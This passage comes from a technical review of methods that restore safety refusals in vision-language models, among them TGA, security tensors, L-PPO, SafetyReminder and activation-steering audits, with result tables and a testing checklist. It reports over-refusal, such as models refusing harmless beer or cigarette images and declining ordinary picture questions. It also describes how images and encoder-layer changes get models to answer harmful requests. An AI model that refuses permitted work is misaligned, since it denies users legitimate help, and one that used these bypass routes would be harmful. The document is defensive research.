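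The logarithm has less effect than its description suggests. Its slope adds only 0.12 to 0.88 to the constant pull of 1 from $-a_j$, so the image keeps moving towards the caption even after it is closer to the caption than the retrieved text is. The logarithm also falls when $b$ falls, so unless the implementation blocks gradients through $\bar R_j$, training can lower the loss by moving the retrieved text away from the caption, which doesn't bring the image any closer.

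The total loss adds the usual language-modelling term, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to each word of the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{word}_i \mid \text{retrieved text, image, instruction, earlier words}).$$

This training does not specifically target harm or refusal. Xu and colleagues used LLaVA's own training images, few of which are harmful, and kept its two training stages. If the model refuses harmful images more often afterwards, the most likely reason is that the images now activate a refusal mechanism the model had already learned from text.

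### How much refusal TGA restores

Xu and colleagues built their model on Mistral-7B and tested it on the same harmful images they used in their diagnosis. The table gives defence success rates in percent. ECSO is the defence that replaces an image with a caption. The safety-tuned model is a language model that received extra safety training on text, followed by ordinary LLaVA-1.5 visual training.

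| Category | Mistral-7B, captions only | Safety-tuned model, images | ECSO, images | TGA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 27.45 | 6.32 | 18.21 | 20.65 |
| Gore | 12.31 | 3.09 | 7.45 | 9.48 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18 | 10.21 | 20.09 | 22.73 |
| Alcohol | 32.52 | 9.33 | 15.69 | 17.92 |
| Cigarettes | 22.57 | 6.72 | 15.33 | 17.29 |
| Guns | 52.46 | 10.85 | 27.44 | 30.83 |
| Knives | 45.91 | 7.98 | 28.59 | 29.42 |

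TGA defended against 30.83% of the gun images, a large improvement over 1.95% for LLaVA-1.6, which also uses Mistral-7B. Depending on the category, TGA's defense rate on images is about half to three quarters of the language model's rate on text. The safety-tuned model's results show that stronger refusal of text does not by itself carry over to images.

ECSO needs no training and comes within 3.4 points of TGA in every category. TGA's advantage is that the decoder still receives the picture. Compared with LLaVA-1.5 retrained on Mistral-7B with the same data, TGA scored higher on ScienceQA (71.7 against 67.9) and MM-Vet (34.6 against 32.9), and about the same on two other visual benchmarks.

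These benchmarks can't detect over-refusal, but the published sample answers suggest it occurs. The TGA model refused to describe the scene in an image of a man drinking beer and in another of a hand holding a cigarette, and the test counts both refusals as successes.

The 5,000 harmful texts in the retrieval collection may also explain part of TGA's defense. TGA defended better when Xu and colleagues retrieved a text as the model answered than when they did not. A photograph of a gun could then bring a harmful text about guns into the prompt, and the model might refuse the text rather than the image. This is probably not the full explanation, because TGA without any retrieved text still defended better than LLaVA-1.5, and giving LLaVA-1.5 a retrieved text did not help it significantly. Repeating the test without the harmful texts would show how much they contribute.

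TGA also doesn't show whether its benefit comes from the layers where refusal forms, because its loss weights every decoder layer equally. Restricting the loss to those layers, and then to an equally long range elsewhere, would test this directly. *MMAligner* (2026) partly addresses the question by using text alone to choose the layer where harmful and harmless requests separate most clearly, and recalibrating the activations of unsafe image inputs. It also tries to keep activations for harmless image inputs unchanged, a safeguard that TGA lacks.

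### Learned inputs that bring out a refusal

Changing every weight may be unnecessary if the refusal mechanism already works and only needs the right input. In *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) froze the model and trained a small addition to its input instead. One version adds a fixed pattern of numbers to every image after resizing. The other inserts a fixed sequence of 100 to 300 vectors between the image tokens and the text tokens. These vectors have the same length as word vectors but don't correspond to any words.

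They trained each version separately on 1,000 image-and-text queries:

- 400 pair a harmful picture with a question that is harmless without it, such as "How can you make someone into this in reality?" beside an injured body. The training answer is a refusal.
- 400 pair a harmless picture with a similarly worded question, such as how to train someone to pilot the aeroplane in the picture.
- 200 are ordinary questions about ordinary pictures.

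For harmless queries, the training target is the model's original answer. The loss penalises any difference between the model's next-word probabilities with and without the addition.

The table gives the percentage of harmful and harmless queries refused. The look-alike queries are harmless questions about flowers and fruit, worded like the harmful ones.

| Model and addition | Harmful | Ordinary harmless | Look-alike harmless | MM-Vet score |
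|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, none | 24.8 | 0.25 | – | 51.3 |
| Image pattern | 84.2 | 7.75 | 35.0 | 47.4 |
| Text vectors | 81.9 | 0.50 | 38.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, none | 19.0 | 0.50 | – | 45.7 |
| Image pattern | 64.5 | 5.75 | 14.5 | 43.6 |
| Text vectors | 65.6 | 1.75 | 16.5 | 44.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, none | 7.7 | 0 | – | 30.9 |
| Image pattern | 49.5 | 6.25 | 20.5 | 29.4 |
| Text vectors | 52.0 | 1.50 | 4.5 | 29.7 |

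The text vectors do nearly as well as the image pattern, or better, and they disturb ordinary answers less. The look-alike column is more worrying, since Llama refused more than a third of these harmless questions. The refusal rate would have been far higher without the 400 similarly worded examples in training. When Li and colleagues left those examples out, all three models refused at least 90% of them, so without them the additions mostly responded to the wording.

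Training covered only gore, insulting gestures, guns and pornography. Refusals rose about as much for political, privacy and racial content, which suggests that the additions use something the model had already learned.

In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Li and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between last-token activations at each layer, both for pairs of harmless requests and for pairs of one harmless and one harmful request. With text, the mixed pairs became less similar than the harmless pairs from about layer 9, and the gap peaked near layer 20. With harmful images, the two kinds of pairs stayed about equally similar. They also compared each query's activations with and without the learned addition. The addition changed activations more for harmful images than for harmless ones, and this difference grew over roughly the same layers, 9 to 20.

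They overstate this result when they call it strong evidence that the additions reactivate the text safety layers. The training loss rewards a new answer to harmful queries and the old answer to harmless ones, so any successful addition has to change the activations for harmful queries more. A mechanism unrelated to text refusal could also act in the middle of the decoder, where models combine the image with the question. A much better test would be to silence the neurons responsible for refusing text, as the ten-model study did, and check whether the new refusals disappear.

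### Training for every depth of the image encoder

TGA and the security tensors assume that the decoder always receives the output of the same encoder layer. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) changed the layer. LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the encoder's second-to-last layer. When they gave it a harmless picture and an openly harmful request but passed the output of other layers to the projector, it often answered requests that it normally refuses. The safety of LLaVA-1.6 and Llama 3.2 Vision also varied with the layer.

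The picture and the request stay the same throughout, so the difference must come from the form in which the image reaches the decoder. This fits the idea that refusal weakens when activations fall outside the range seen in training. This condition does not arise for users of an ordinary model, but it matters to developers who shorten the encoder to save time or combine the outputs of several encoder layers.

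Their remedy, L-PPO, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training favours those that score well. The score comes from a reward model that they trained on 160,000 examples of human preferences between answers. The quantity to maximise is

$$R = r(x, y) - \eta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and the second term penalises it for drifting from the original model. The encoder and the projector stay frozen. Only small added matrices in the decoder, called adapters, change. Training uses the output of one chosen encoder layer at a time, so covering every depth takes a separate run for each. Bachu and colleagues leave joint training for later work, partly because it might weaken the protection at each layer.

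L-PPO lowered attack success on all three test sets. The table shows results for one of them, 100 combinations of harmful requests and safe pictures given to LLaVA-1.5. The classifier is Llama Guard, and the human figures average three volunteers' ratings of only a sample of the answers.

| Encoder layers used | Classifier, before | Classifier, after | Humans, before | Humans, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
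| 1–8 | 75.4 | 45.2 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| 9–16 | 70.0 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 20.0 |
| 17–24 | 48.5 | 21.3 | 66.0 | 12.7 |

The classifier's and the volunteers' ratings both showed an improvement, but the classifier rated the early layers most harmful and the volunteers rated the late layers most harmful. The early-layer answers are often incoherent, and a classifier may flag a muddled reply that a person would consider harmless. Accuracy on VQA-v2, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, was 25% with the early layers and 74% with the late ones. Both sets of ratings support the claim that harmfulness varies across the encoder, but any ranking of the layers depends on the scorer.

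Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on example answers, lowered the classifier's average from 64.6% to only 55.1%, while L-PPO lowered it to 38.0%. L-PPO left VQA-v2 accuracy almost unchanged, and the trained model refused slightly fewer harmless but alarmingly worded questions than the original. Some of L-PPO's gains are weaker than they appear. In one example, the trained model answered a request for bomb instructions with "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you're asking," which is safe but not a refusal.

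### A learned reminder in the middle of an answer

The methods above act before the model starts writing. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often write harmful instructions and then end with a warning that the activity is illegal. Wei and colleagues had already found such warnings in harmful answers. Tang and colleagues found that the warnings cluster at the start and end of answers, with few in the middle. They infer that the model recognises the harm but fails to act on it partway through.

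SafetyReminder checks the answer every 16 tokens. It adds four learned vectors to the end of the text and gives the last token's activation at the top decoder layer to a classifier trained on 512 harmful and harmless text requests. If the classifier's score passes 0.8, the vectors stay and the model continues from there, usually with a refusal; otherwise, SafetyReminder removes them. The words already written remain in either case, so the start of a harmful answer can still reach the user.

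Training the four vectors used 512 examples. Each harmful example contains the beginning of a harmful answer, then the vectors, then a safe reply for the model to learn. Harmless examples train the model to continue as though the vectors were absent. A second loss uses the classifier to push activations towards the correct label.

In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, average attack success over four tests was 78.4% with no defence, 74.7% with only the classifier's loss, 19.7% with only the writing loss, and 6.2% with both. Making the activations look harmful to a classifier therefore barely changed the answers unless training also taught the model what to write. Tang and colleagues suspect that training made the vectors satisfy the classifier without affecting the model's decision. The result limits how far TGA's success generalises. Like the classifier's loss, TGA never trains on refusals, but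 it moves activations at every layer towards those of real text, whereas the classifier's loss checks a single reading at the top of the model.

Across six sets of harmful requests and attacks, SafetyReminder cut average attack success from 76.1% to 5.0% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% in Qwen2-VL-7B. With ASTRA, a run-time steering defence, the averages were 13.3% and 7.8%, although ASTRA did better than SafetyReminder against optimised images. SafetyReminder did not lower MM-Vet scores, but refusals on that benchmark rose from 2.3% to 3.7% in LLaVA and from 3.7% to 4.1% in Qwen. The tests did not include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, which had shown a weakness in the security tensors.

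### Cost, data and reversibility

| Method | What changes | Examples needed | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGA | All weights | 1.2 million images, each with a caption and a retrieved text | None, or one retrieval |
| L-PPO | Adapters in the decoder, for one encoder layer | A set of harmful requests, plus 160,000 preference examples for the reward model | None |
| Security tensors | The input | 1,000 queries | Up to 300 extra input vectors |
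| SafetyReminder | The answer as the model writes it | 512 queries and 512 texts | A check every 16 tokens |
| ShiftDC | Activations | A few hundred requests | A caption and one more pass |
| ReGap | Activations | 472 harmful requests, plus harmless ones | Two partial passes |

TGA needs by far the most compute. Xu and colleagues trained on 64 GPUs, so the method suits developers who are already building a vision-language model. It might not need the full training set. With a random 100,000 training samples, the defence rate was 18.6%, not far below the full version's 21% average, and corrupting a fifth of the captions lowered it only to 17.0%.

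Training the security tensors took 300 to 500 passes over the 1,000 queries, at about three minutes per pass on a single GPU, or 15 to 25 hours in total. Bachu and colleagues used two to four smaller GPUs. The run-time corrections need no training, only some forward passes to estimate a direction, but they add computation to every request. For a developer serving millions of requests, training might soon use less computation overall.

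The kind of data matters as much as the amount. Security tensors and SafetyReminder train on harmful image queries paired with refusals, which requires collecting such queries. How often the model refuses by mistake depends largely on the harmless queries chosen as counterparts. TGA and MARS need no harmful images, so they are easier to extend to categories for which developers cannot legally or ethically collect images.

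A developer can switch off a run-time correction, a security tensor or SafetyReminder for a single request, or adjust it after complaints about over-refusal. Adapters are almost as easy to remove if they are kept separate from the main weights. Undoing TGA means going back to a different model. With open weights, though, anyone who downloads the model can also leave out a detachable defence, whereas a change to the weights is included in the download and takes further training to remove.

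## Choosing the layer and judging the correction

A developer who wants a run-time correction has to choose a direction and a layer. Published results are a poor guide because each group tested its own method with its own models, test sets and scorer. In July 2026, Yin and colleagues ran the same tests on several corrections. They edited five models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B) at three decoder layers, one layer at a time, for a total of 15 settings. The layers were roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model.

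The harmful inputs came from FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench. Yin and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused as text, so the text-only refusal rate is 100% by construction. A correction's score is how much of that refusal it restores when an image is present. They counted an answer as a refusal when it opened with a stock refusal phrase.

### One shift for harmless and harmful images

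They ran each request as text only, with a harmless image, and with a harmful image. They then subtracted the text-only activation from each of the other two and averaged the shifts for each kind of image. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the two average shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.949, and harmful images moved activations further. Across the 15 settings, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, so both kinds of image move activations in similar directions.

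An earlier result also suggests that most of the damage to refusal comes from having an image at all. When Liu and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B openly harmful text with ordinary photographs, it gave unsafe answers 61.5% of the time. The figure was 56.9% with blank images and 57.2% with noise added to the photographs.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the direction of the shift signals that an image is present, and that only its size distinguishes harmful images from harmless ones. Their probe results don't support the second claim. A probe that used only the activation's position along the shared direction had an average AUROC of 0.66, not far above chance. Probes that used the whole activation averaged 0.988, and did just as well after the researchers removed the shared direction. Much of the information that separates the two kinds of image is therefore elsewhere in the activation, although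 some of it may concern style rather than harm.

Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. In all 15 settings, every prompt's shift had a positive cosine with the average shift, but they define that average to include the prompt being tested. With 130 prompts, even random vectors would have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{130} \approx 0.09$ with their own average, and in 4,096 dimensions nearly all of those cosines would be positive. The size of the cosine is better evidence, because it averaged 0.68 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, far above 0.09.

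### Subtracting the shared shift

The main correction in the audit subtracts this direction at one layer:

$$\tilde h^\ell = h^\ell - \alpha\,\|\Delta^\ell(x)\|\,u^\ell .$$

Here $\Delta^\ell(x)$ is the shift that a harmless image causes for request $x$, $u^\ell$ is the average harmless-image shift scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength, normally 1.

In an invented model whose activations have two numbers, suppose harmless images shift the activation from its text-only position by $(10, 0)$ on average, and harmful images by $(12, 4)$. The cosine between these shifts is 0.949, as in LLaVA. For a request with these shifts, the correction subtracts $(10, 0)$, which reduces the harmful image's shift from $(12, 4)$ to $(2, 4)$.

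At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image lowered refusal from 100% to 15.9% on 63 held-out requests, and the correction raised it to 61.9%. A random vector of the same length left refusal at 15.9%.

The strength of the correction matters more than Yin and colleagues suggest. In their test of 40 prompts, refusal rose from 32.5% to 57.5% between strengths 1.0 and 1.5, where they describe it as levelling off, and reached 72.5% at 2.0. Even at strength 1, the correction probably pushes the activation past its text-only position along the average direction, because it subtracts the full length of the shift when only about two thirds of a typical shift's length lies along that direction. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general push towards refusal, in addition to any reversal of the image's effect.

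The table gives the gain in refusal, in percentage points, at the three layers of each model. The held-out figures come from the test with random controls, and the others come from the run that compared all the corrections.

| Model | Layers | Held-out test: early, middle, late | Comparison run: early, middle, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8, 16, 24 | 6, 46, 69 | 8, 19, 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10, 20, 30 | 6, 28, 54 | 12, 12, 15 |
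| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7, 14, 21 | 12, 23, 62 | 6, 11, 32 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 6, 14, 22 | 6, 52, 79 | 0, 15, 23 |
| Pixtral-12B | 10, 20, 30 | 29, 69, 70 | 28, 60, 53 |

In the held-out test, the gain grew from early to middle to late layers in all five models. In the comparison run, the late layer still did better than the early one in every model, but Pixtral-12B did best at the middle layer.

The average gain from the correction is 41 points in one run and 22 in the other. Yin and colleagues explain that the comparison run mixed prompts used to calculate the direction with held-out ones. Mixing them would normally make a correction look better, but the mixed run gives the lower figures. The uncorrected rate at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B is 15.9% in both runs, so something about the correction probably changed. I consider the ranking of layers fairly solid and any single percentage provisional.

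### What a random vector can rule out

For each setting, Yin and colleagues subtracted the random vector's gain from the correction's gain on the same prompts and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the difference. The interval lay above zero in 13 of 15 settings.

If no correction worked and the 15 tests were independent, each would have a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, and at least one would pass about 32% of the time. The Bonferroni method lowers this risk by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and 11 settings still pass under it. The four failures are the earliest layers of four models, and Pixtral-12B is the only model whose earliest layer passes.

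These controls show that the gain doesn't come from disturbing the model by a given amount, but they are weaker evidence that the direction is special. A random vector of length 20 in 4,096 dimensions has a component of only about 0.25 along any particular direction, so it barely changes anything the model uses. A direction with some meaning should easily do better.

Researchers working on text and audio models have used stricter controls:

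- **Directions with no harm in them.** *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) describes vectors calculated from two sets of harmless inputs. These moved the model's first-word preference for refusal by more than random vectors did, though by little compared with the real direction.
- **Shuffled labels.** *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a direction from a probe trained on scrambled labels, which had no effect at moderate strength.
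- **Equal side effects.** In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), random vectors of equal length moved refusal by at most 0.02. The researchers then lengthened the random vectors by 1.7 to 4.7 times, until they disturbed harmless answers as much as the real direction did, and the real direction still had more effect on refusal in every model.

A single random vector isn't enough either. In the *Geometry* experiments, one of three random vectors partly broke the model's refusals at a strength larger than the activation itself. A tester who tried only that vector would reject a good direction, and one who tried only one of the others would miss the danger of large edits.

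### No correction wins in every model

Besides the shared shift, Yin and colleagues tested a "CMRM-like" vector, a "ShiftDC-like" vector and a prompt instruction to ignore the image, which works without directly editing the activations. The instruction came in a plain version and an emphatic one marked as a critical system message. The table gives refusal rates in percent on harmful image inputs at each model's late layer, from the comparison run.

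| Model | No correction | Shared shift | CMRM-like | ShiftDC-like | Plain instruction | Emphatic instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 16.9 | 27.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 70.8 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 33.3 | 47.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 17.0 | 76.6 |

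On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding a sentence to the prompt worked better than every edit to the activations at all three layers. The sentence had no effect on LLaVA, and on Pixtral-12B only its emphatic form worked.

The instruction doesn't seem to work by making the model ignore the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 73.5% of multiple-choice picture questions correctly both with and without the instruction, but only 26.5% when it had no picture. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the instruction moved the activation slightly further from its text-only position. Qwen may be treating the instruction as a sign that the image is suspicious. If so, it could also refuse more harmless requests, which the multiple-choice test probably wouldn't show.

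Yin and colleagues ranked the corrections by weighing refusal gained against accuracy lost. A correction is on the "Pareto front" of a setting if no other correction restores more refusal while losing less accuracy. The instruction was on the front in 9 of 15 settings, the shared shift in 7, the ShiftDC-like vector in 7, and the CMRM-like vector in 2.

The random vector also made the front in two settings, both in Pixtral-12B. In one of them it lowered refusal, but the model happened to answer three more of the 98 picture questions correctly, so counts like these partly reflect noise. Yin and colleagues prefer the shared shift for LLaVA because its worst accuracy loss is lower, a difference of two or three questions out of 98. But at the late layers of the two LLaVA models, the ShiftDC-like vector restored 18 and 40 points more refusal.

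In a second test, with 190 questions in English, no edit to the activations lowered accuracy by more than 2.6 points. But in both tests the CMRM-like vector and the shared shift have identical accuracy in every row. Two different edits are unlikely to match exactly 30 times, so one column is probably a copy of the other. The match also weakens the claim that the shared shift is the only correction whose accuracy loss stays within the noise in every model family.

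Directions from one model did not work in another. Only LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations of the same length, 5,120 numbers, so Yin and colleagues swapped directions between those two. The cosines between their directions were 0.007 to 0.038, and about 0.011 is typical for random vectors of that length. At the middle layer, Pixtral-12B refused 15% of 20 harmful prompts without correction, 75% with its own direction and 10% with LLaVA's.

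This is less informative than it sounds, because the two decoders come from separately trained language models, and nothing in that training makes the thousandth number in one model's activation vector mean the same as the thousandth in the other's. Two vision-language models built on the same language model, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B, would be a fairer test. Recalibrating is quick in any case, since it took 50 to 97 prompts with harmless images per setting and a few minutes on one GPU.

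### How close the tested versions are to the published ones

CMRM, as Liu and colleagues published it, subtracts at every layer the difference that a meaningless image makes. The audit's "CMRM-like" vector uses no images. It contrasts text requests that the model refused with text requests that it answered, and the audit applies it at one layer. The audit's shared shift is much closer to the published method than the CMRM-like vector is, so the poor performance of "CMRM-like" is weak evidence about CMRM.

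Zou and colleagues' published version of ShiftDC generates a caption for each input and removes only the part of that input's shift that lies along the text safety direction. The audit's version, which uses neither a caption nor a safety direction, subtracts the average harmless-image shift from the average harmful-image shift, scales the difference up to the length of the shared shift, and removes it from every input.

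In the invented model, that difference is $(12, 4) - (10, 0) = (2, 4)$, with a length of 4.5. Stretching it to length 10 gives $(4.5, 8.9)$. Subtracting this moves a harmful image's activation from $(12, 4)$ to $(7.5, -4.9)$, which leaves most of the shared shift in place and overcorrects the second number, subtracting more than twice its value. The correction raised refusal to 89.6% in Qwen2-VL-2B, which suggests that the direction in which harmful and harmless images differ has a strong effect on refusal in that model, but this result isn't evidence about ShiftDC.

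Yin and colleagues say that they left out the training pipelines, a contrastive classifier for CMRM and an optimisation for ShiftDC. Neither published method has such a step, since both calculate their vectors directly from activations.

### Which way the refusal direction points

The CMRM-like vector had a positive cosine with the shared image shift in all 15 settings, 0.35 on average. Yin and colleagues don't state the vector's sign, which determines how to interpret this result. If the vector runs from refused to answered prompts, as its effect on refusal implies, an image moves activations towards those of text the model answers. With the opposite sign, images would push activations towards refusal, and subtracting the image's shift should then have lowered refusal.

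The usual convention is the reverse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Adding the resulting vector made a text model refuse to list the health benefits of yoga. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a positive strength likewise induces refusal and a negative one compliance. A developer who put a vector from either study into Yin and colleagues' formula would switch refusal off.

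Arditi and colleagues' method for choosing a vector catches sign errors. They calculated a candidate for every layer and several token positions, then tested on separate examples whether adding it caused refusals and removing it prevented them. A vector with the wrong sign fails the first test but can pass the second, because removing a direction has the same effect whichever way the vector points.

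Yin and colleagues also calculate the chance of 15 positive cosines as $0.5^{15}$, about 3 in 100,000. This treats three layers of one model as independent, although each layer builds on the one before. Counting each model once gives $0.5^5$, or about 3%, which is still evidence of a real overlap, but weaker.

### Refusals beyond the first words

The audit's largest weakness is its scorer. Yin and colleagues looked for refusal phrases only at the first step of the answer and credited this protocol to Arditi and colleagues. But Arditi and colleagues searched whole answers of up to 512 tokens and also used a safety classifier to check them for harmful content.

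When Yin and colleagues rescored the answers with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an independent judge, the shared shift's average gain fell from 41 points to 8. The correction still raised refusal in 14 of 15 settings and beat the random vector in 13.

The judge counts evasive replies as refusals, so the uncorrected models had only 5 to 19 points left to gain, and an 8-point gain is a good part of that. But by the judge's scores, the images had hardly broken refusal before the correction, and the correction mostly turned evasive replies into ones with a stock opening. Which scorer is more accurate depends on what the evasive replies contained. The judge's rubric would help settle this, but the paper's reference to the appendix that should contain it is blank.

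A model can also become less likely to open with a refusal without giving harmful answers. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, removing a direction lowered the models' first-word preference for refusal, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from 75% in one model to none in another. A judge that reads the whole answer also needs more than two labels. *DUAL-Bench* counts safe completions separately, and a further category for incoherent replies would catch edits that break the model.

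### Why the best layer to edit may lie elsewhere

The layer where an edit works best can be far from the layer where the problem starts, so the depth results don't show that images weaken refusal in late layers.

In a hypothetical model, an image's effect enters the last token's activation at layer 5, layer 15 uses it to weaken a refusal signal, and layer 25 turns that signal into words. Removing the effect at layer 5 addresses the cause, but if the edit changes only the last token, layers 6 to 14 can put the effect back by reading from the image tokens. An edit at layer 20 leaves the cause in place and restores the weakened signal before layer 25 uses it. By layer 30, the model may already have chosen its first word.

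Qwen2.5-VL-7B seems to fit this. *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* reported that blocking its layers 12–14 raised attack success, so refusal depends on them. In the audit's held-out test, editing layer 14 raised refusal by 23 points, and editing layer 21 raised it by 62.

Probe accuracy is not a reliable guide to the best layer either. At layer 10 of LLaVA-1.5-13B, a probe separated harmful from harmless images with an AUROC of 0.998, but the edit there gained only 6 points. At layer 30, the probe's AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.981, but the edit gained 54 points. A developer who chose the layer by probe accuracy would have picked the worst of the three. Guo and colleagues saw a related gap when removing drift in earlier layers changed the refusal reading mainly in later ones.

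Two features of the audit probably exaggerate the advantage of late layers. The edit at each layer is as long as the image's shift at that layer, and activations usually grow longer with depth, so late edits may be larger. The random control doesn't correct for this because it matches edit length only within a layer. The scorer also uses only the answer's opening words, which late edits affect most directly. Repeating the test with each edit scaled to the same fraction of the activation's length, and scoring whole answers, would separate these effects from a real difference between layers.

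Three layers per model are also too few to find a peak. The best layer and token position vary between text models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, the best refusal vector came from layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen 3 8B, each at a different token position. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) describes choosing the layer where refused and answered prompts lie furthest apart along the direction, which takes less compute. This rule picked layer 11 in one text model, and removing that direction throughout the model lowered refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. The rule worked there, but it measures only separation, and LLaVA-1.5-13B is a reason to also test the effect of intervening at the chosen layer.

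### When refusal blocks a correct answer

A correction that strengthens refusal can also suppress good answers. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, published in August 2026, Gupta and Chakraborty asked three models harmless questions about images, once with an ordinary instruction and once with one telling them to be safe and cautious and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. They used 2,000 questions from each of three sets: VQA-v2, GQA, which tests relations between objects, and POPE, which asks whether a given object is in the image.

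Qwen3-VL-8B answered every question under the ordinary instruction. Under the cautious instruction, it declined 32% of the questions in VQA-v2, 28% in GQA and 56% in POPE. When asked where a bus was, it replied "On the street" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. LLaVA-1.6 declined only 3–13% of questions under the cautious instruction.

They then calculated a direction at each layer, the average activation for declined questions minus the average for answered ones, and subtracted it while the model ran. The table gives the percentage of questions in each category under the cautious instruction, before and after the subtraction.

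| Model and question set | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VQA-v2 | 63 → 81 | 32 → 9 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GQA | 53 → 63 | 28 → 5 | 19 → 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 41 → 68 | 56 → 1 | 3 → 33 |
| Phi-3-Vision, VQA-v2 | 34 → 39 | 44 → 33 | 22 → 28 |
| Phi-3-Vision, GQA | 33 → 45 | 40 → 30 | 27 → 25 |
| Phi-3-Vision, POPE | 55 → 85 | 36 → 10 | 9 → 5 |

Phi-3-Vision's results on POPE best support the claim that the model had the right answer and refusal suppressed it. Declined questions fell by 26 points, correct answers rose by 30 and wrong answers fell. Qwen3-VL-8B's results on VQA-v2 support the claim nearly as well. On POPE, though, Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers rose by 27 points and its wrong answers by 30. POPE questions have yes-or-no answers, so the recovered answers were no better than guesses. Gupta and Chakraborty call the increase in wrong answers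 modest, but a 30-point increase is not.

Some of the declined answers on POPE may not be refusals. The researchers counted any reply containing "not visible" as declining. But when asked whether there was a car in a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B said "No" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one, and both replies mean that there was no car.

To show that the model still used the image when it declined, they blurred the picture and measured how much the score of the model's first word changed at each layer. The score changed for declined questions too, but the first word of a declined answer is the start of a refusal, so this shows only that the image affected the refusal. The recovered correct answers are better evidence that the correct answer was available inside the model.

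Subtracting the direction layer by layer changed the share of declined VQA-v2 questions only modestly at early layers and much more at later ones. This resembles the audit's pattern and raises some of the same doubts, since the edit's length again varies by layer and the study has no random control. If the pattern is real, the late layers where an edit can restore the most refusal are also those where pushing towards refusal most harms the model's answers to harmless questions. When Gupta and Chakraborty added their direction instead of subtracting it, Qwen3-VL-8B declined 45% of VQA-v2 questions, up from 32%, and its correct answers fell from 63% to 51%.

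Their direction concerns caution about unclear evidence, which may differ from refusal of harmful requests. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) treats ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harm as separate reasons for declining, each with its own direction. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes a set-up closer to the problem here. Its instruction concerns harmful requests but its image questions are harmless, so any safety refusal has spilled over from the instruction. Yin and colleagues' picture questions wouldn't reveal much of this spillover, because they are ordinary multiple-choice items with nothing alarming in them.

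### A checklist

The order matters, because a mistake in an early step makes the later results uninterpretable.

1. Run every request with and without the image in the same session, and count the answers that change. If the image doesn't lower refusal in this model, there is nothing to restore.
2. Separate requests that state the harm in words from those where only the picture carries it. Write a text counterpart for each picture in the second group and check that the model refuses it.
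3. Settle the scoring before trying any correction. Score whole answers as refusal, safe help, harmful help or incoherent, and have people label a sample of both text and image answers.
4. Divide the data into three parts, one for calculating the direction, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for the final result. Keep at least one whole test set for the final part.
5. Write down which average you subtract from which. Then add the vector to harmless text requests and check that refusals rise, or reverse the sign.
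6. Try the edit at every layer, one layer at a time, with strengths set as a fraction of the activation's length. Choose by the effect on complete answers, and treat probe accuracy as background.
7. At the chosen layer, repeat the test with at least ten random vectors of the same length, with a vector calculated from two harmless sets, and with random vectors long enough to disturb harmless answers equally.
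8. Try a plain instruction in the prompt. If it does as well on steps 7 and 9, use it, because it is easier to maintain.
9. Measure the cost on ordinary picture questions, on harmless requests that sound alarming, and on harmless pictures paired with the same wording as harmful ones. Count refusals and wrong answers separately. MOSSBench, a set of harmless image requests that models tend to refuse, covers part of this.
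10. Report the difference from the random control on the same prompts, with a confidence interval that allows for the number of settings tried.
11. Have someone who knows the direction and the layer try to defeat the correction. Yin and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither and left this test to later work.
12. Start again from step 1 for every new model, including a new version of the same one.
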